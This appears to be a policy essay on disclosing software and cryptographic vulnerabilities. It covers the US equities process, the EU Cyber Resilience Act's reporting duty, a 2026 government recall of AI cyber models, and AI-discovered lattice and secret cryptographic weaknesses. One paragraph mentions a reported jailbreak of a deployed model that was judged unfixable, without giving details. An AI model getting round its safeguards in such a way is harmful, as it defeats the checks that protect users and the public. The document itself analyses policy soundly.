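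The process has well-known gaps. Agreements with foreign governments or with companies that sell vulnerabilities can keep a flaw out of it. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it is one of the agencies that most want to keep vulnerabilities secret. Little is made public. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that figure doesn't show how dangerous the other 9% were or how long the agency had used the disclosed flaws before reporting them. An official report for the 2023 fiscal year said the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep secret, but didn't say how many it was still withholding. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the process is biased.

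### The European duty to report

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes the decision away from manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU when they know attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under the text adopted in 2024, this duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. Most of the law's other requirements follow on 11 December 2027.

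If the maker of the document reader learned that someone was breaking into clinics through its program, it would have 24 hours to tell the authorities, probably long before it had a patch. Small companies also have to report, but they don't face fines for missing that deadline.

In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act would give governments a live list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or thieves could steal. The final text partly addresses this objection by letting the national team that first receives a report delay sharing it with others for security reasons. The law is also much narrower than China's reporting rule, because it covers only flaws already under attack. At least one attacker already knows about such a flaw, so reporting it to officials adds less risk than reporting one known only to its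 finder. The reporting duty falls on manufacturers, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory that finds a flaw in someone else's program or require European governments to disclose the flaws they find.

### Washington and the models

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which is much longer than the early-access period. Officials could use the early access to search government software for flaws, but the same searches would also find vulnerabilities that could be used in attacks.

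The government soon showed that it could act without companies' voluntary cooperation. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for approved defenders. *Policy Pulse* reported that the government used its export-control authority on 12 June to have both models withdrawn, and called this the first government recall of a deployed frontier cyber model. The models became available again on 1 July.

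Little is known about the reasons for the order. An anonymous blog post, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026), says it rested on an Amazon report about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the post, Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who had earlier warned about China's reporting rule and helped renegotiate an international agreement on exports of hacking tools. She concluded that no jailbreak had occurred and that the technique "cannot meaningfully be fixed". The post is a weak source, and Anthropic itself chose to show Moussouris the report. But if the account is right, the government acted on a technical judgement that almost nobody outside could examine, and approved defenders lost access to a strong model for 19 days.

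Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the testing framework. A company planning a release therefore can't know which findings would lead to a recall, and defenders can't know how long they will have access to a tool they depend on.

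### A cryptographic result that Anthropic published

Within a week in late 2026, one set of cryptography findings came out in full and another stayed secret, which allows an unusually clear comparison.

Websites, banks and messaging programs protect data with methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so governments want everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Several of NIST's new standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

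Anthropic had published a first set of results in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. Anthropic consulted outside academics, sent advance copies to governments and companies, and coordinated with HAWK's developers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). This was close to the normal procedure for software, with HAWK's developers in the role of the vendor.

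The November results concerned a whole family of methods. On 16 November, Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers and also informed the US government. It published four papers on 30 November, and the reviewers released the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. One of the four papers describes a new attack on certain structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The others support the security of some lattice systems.

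The attack is "quasi-polynomial", which describes how the number of steps it needs grows with the size of the problem, *n*. An exponential attack might need 2^*n* steps and a quasi-polynomial one *n*^(log *n*). When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, the exponential attack goes from 2^256 steps to 2^512, and the quasi-polynomial one only from 2^64 to 2^81. Making the problem larger therefore protects users much less than cryptographers had believed.

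The Cryptography Incident Review Group gives two reasons why the new standards are not in danger yet. First, the simple formula leaves out enormous fixed overhead. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which is vastly more than older attacks need. Second, the two standards become stronger by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so the improvement in the attack doesn't apply to them in the same way.

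The reviewers expected somebody to improve the attack soon. They advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods that are based on different mathematics, and design systems so that methods can be replaced quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concluded that the attack did not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

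### The findings that stayed secret

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems. The NSA nevertheless told owners of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight large technology companies backed the call, and British and Australian agencies joined it (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

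Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates.

| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
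|---|---|---|
| Cryptography concerned | Mathematics behind the new standards | Some methods in use now |
| What the public has | Four papers | Word that the weaknesses exist |
| Who assessed them | Named outside cryptographers, NIST | Governments, and companies they briefed |
| Advice | Continue the move to new methods | Make the move faster |

The two sets of findings were easy to confuse. Anyone who confused them might have postponed the change that officials wanted, because the secret findings reduced confidence in the old methods while the lattice papers reduced confidence in the new ones. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell on 2 December whether the warning referred to the lattice papers. The next day Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.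 A sentence in the original warning saying that the two were unrelated would have prevented much of this confusion and told attackers almost nothing.

### What each choice told people

Publishing the lattice papers gave adversaries a complete method and a direction for improving it. It did little immediate harm, because the attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. It also gave defenders an explanation they could check, and time to adjust standards before the attack improves.

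The secret findings helped adversaries in a different way, by letting them know that cryptography people rely on has weaknesses and that a strong AI model can find them. Two laboratories made such discoveries separately, so neither discovery was likely a fluke. This is a pure case of Bostrom's idea hazard. The knowledge matters most to a state that has good mathematicians and a good model of its own, but was unsure whether to assign them to the problem.

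Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, gave a further clue when he told people in a post to worry about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The NSA was more reserved in its guidance. It did not say that any of these methods is broken, and it even accepted a larger version of RSA as a stopgap. Prince's post may therefore have told adversaries more than the official documents did, though it also gave defenders the plainest advice.

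Officials had little choice but to say something. Governments had been urging the move to post-quantum cryptography for years, and many organisations had put it off. Another reminder that gave no reason would probably have had little effect.

How soon an organization needs to replace its encryption depends on three lengths of time, which the cryptographer Michele Mosca combined in a rule. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old method in *z* years. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, attackers will be able to read some of the data while it still matters, because they can record it now and decrypt it later. A clinic whose records must stay private for 20 years and which needs four years to change its systems is safe only if *z* is more than 24. The clinic could learn from the warning that *z* had become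 smaller, but not by how much.

The companies' own plans are a better guide than their wording. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems sooner. A June 2026 order gave the US government's most important systems until 2030 to change how they protect keys and until 2031 to change signatures. Both companies know the undisclosed details, and they are spending money to finish at least three years before those deadlines. They may have other reasons, such as wanting to look responsible or having an easier job than a government. But a technician who has to set a timetable without those details could reasonably copy theirs.

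### Who should check before publication?

The lattice case is good evidence for outside review. Specialists established within two weeks that the standards were not in immediate danger, and their statement came out with the papers instead of after a panic. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) could therefore cover both the papers and the statement on the day of publication. The review had limits, since Anthropic chose who would see the results and every extra reader could leak them. But once the papers were public, anyone who distrusted the reviewers could check the mathematics.

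Outsiders can't examine the secret findings, but the case for secrecy is stronger for weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption than for most software flaws. No single vendor can release a patch, replacing the encryption takes years, and nothing can protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, so a 90-day disclosure deadline makes no sense. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers software flaws and sets no deadline for mathematical weaknesses.

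The difficulty is that the NSA, which holds the secret, both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it gains from a weakness for as long as other countries haven't fixed it. Distrust of the agency has a precedent. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a NIST standard for generating random numbers, and NIST later withdrew the method. In the present case, however, an agency that mainly wanted to keep the weaknesses for attack would have had little reason to tell the world to replace the affected encryption. The NSA could still use them against anyone who is slow to replace that encryption, and against traffic it has already collected.

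Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST, not the NSA, speaking for it publicly. He also argues that vague warnings lead to panic, which makes a large upgrade more expensive. His post, updated on 7 December, cites a Reuters report from the day before that the NSA had already imposed a halt on the laboratories' AI research into cryptography and had proposed rules for future work. He thinks a halt is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar argument, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have an interest in continuing their research, but their separate discoveries support the argument. If two American laboratories made these discoveries within months, a third party probably can too.

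A halt would also end reports of failed attacks, the most useful kind of negative result. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks laboratories to report which systems they attacked without success, what they tried and how much effort they spent. Such reports would show attackers which systems are not worth attacking, but they would also help everyone else choose what to install, which defenders must do before they can replace anything.

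Cryptographers with no role in espionage could review the findings in confidence and publish only a judgement of how soon each type of system needs replacing. The two companies could tie full publication to a milestone, such as a set share of web traffic using the new methods, with a final date so that slow organisations can't postpone it forever. They could also publish hashes of their findings now. Both are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, but once the details are published, a hash would at least let outsiders confirm that the companies had them by a certain day and see how long everybody else went without them.
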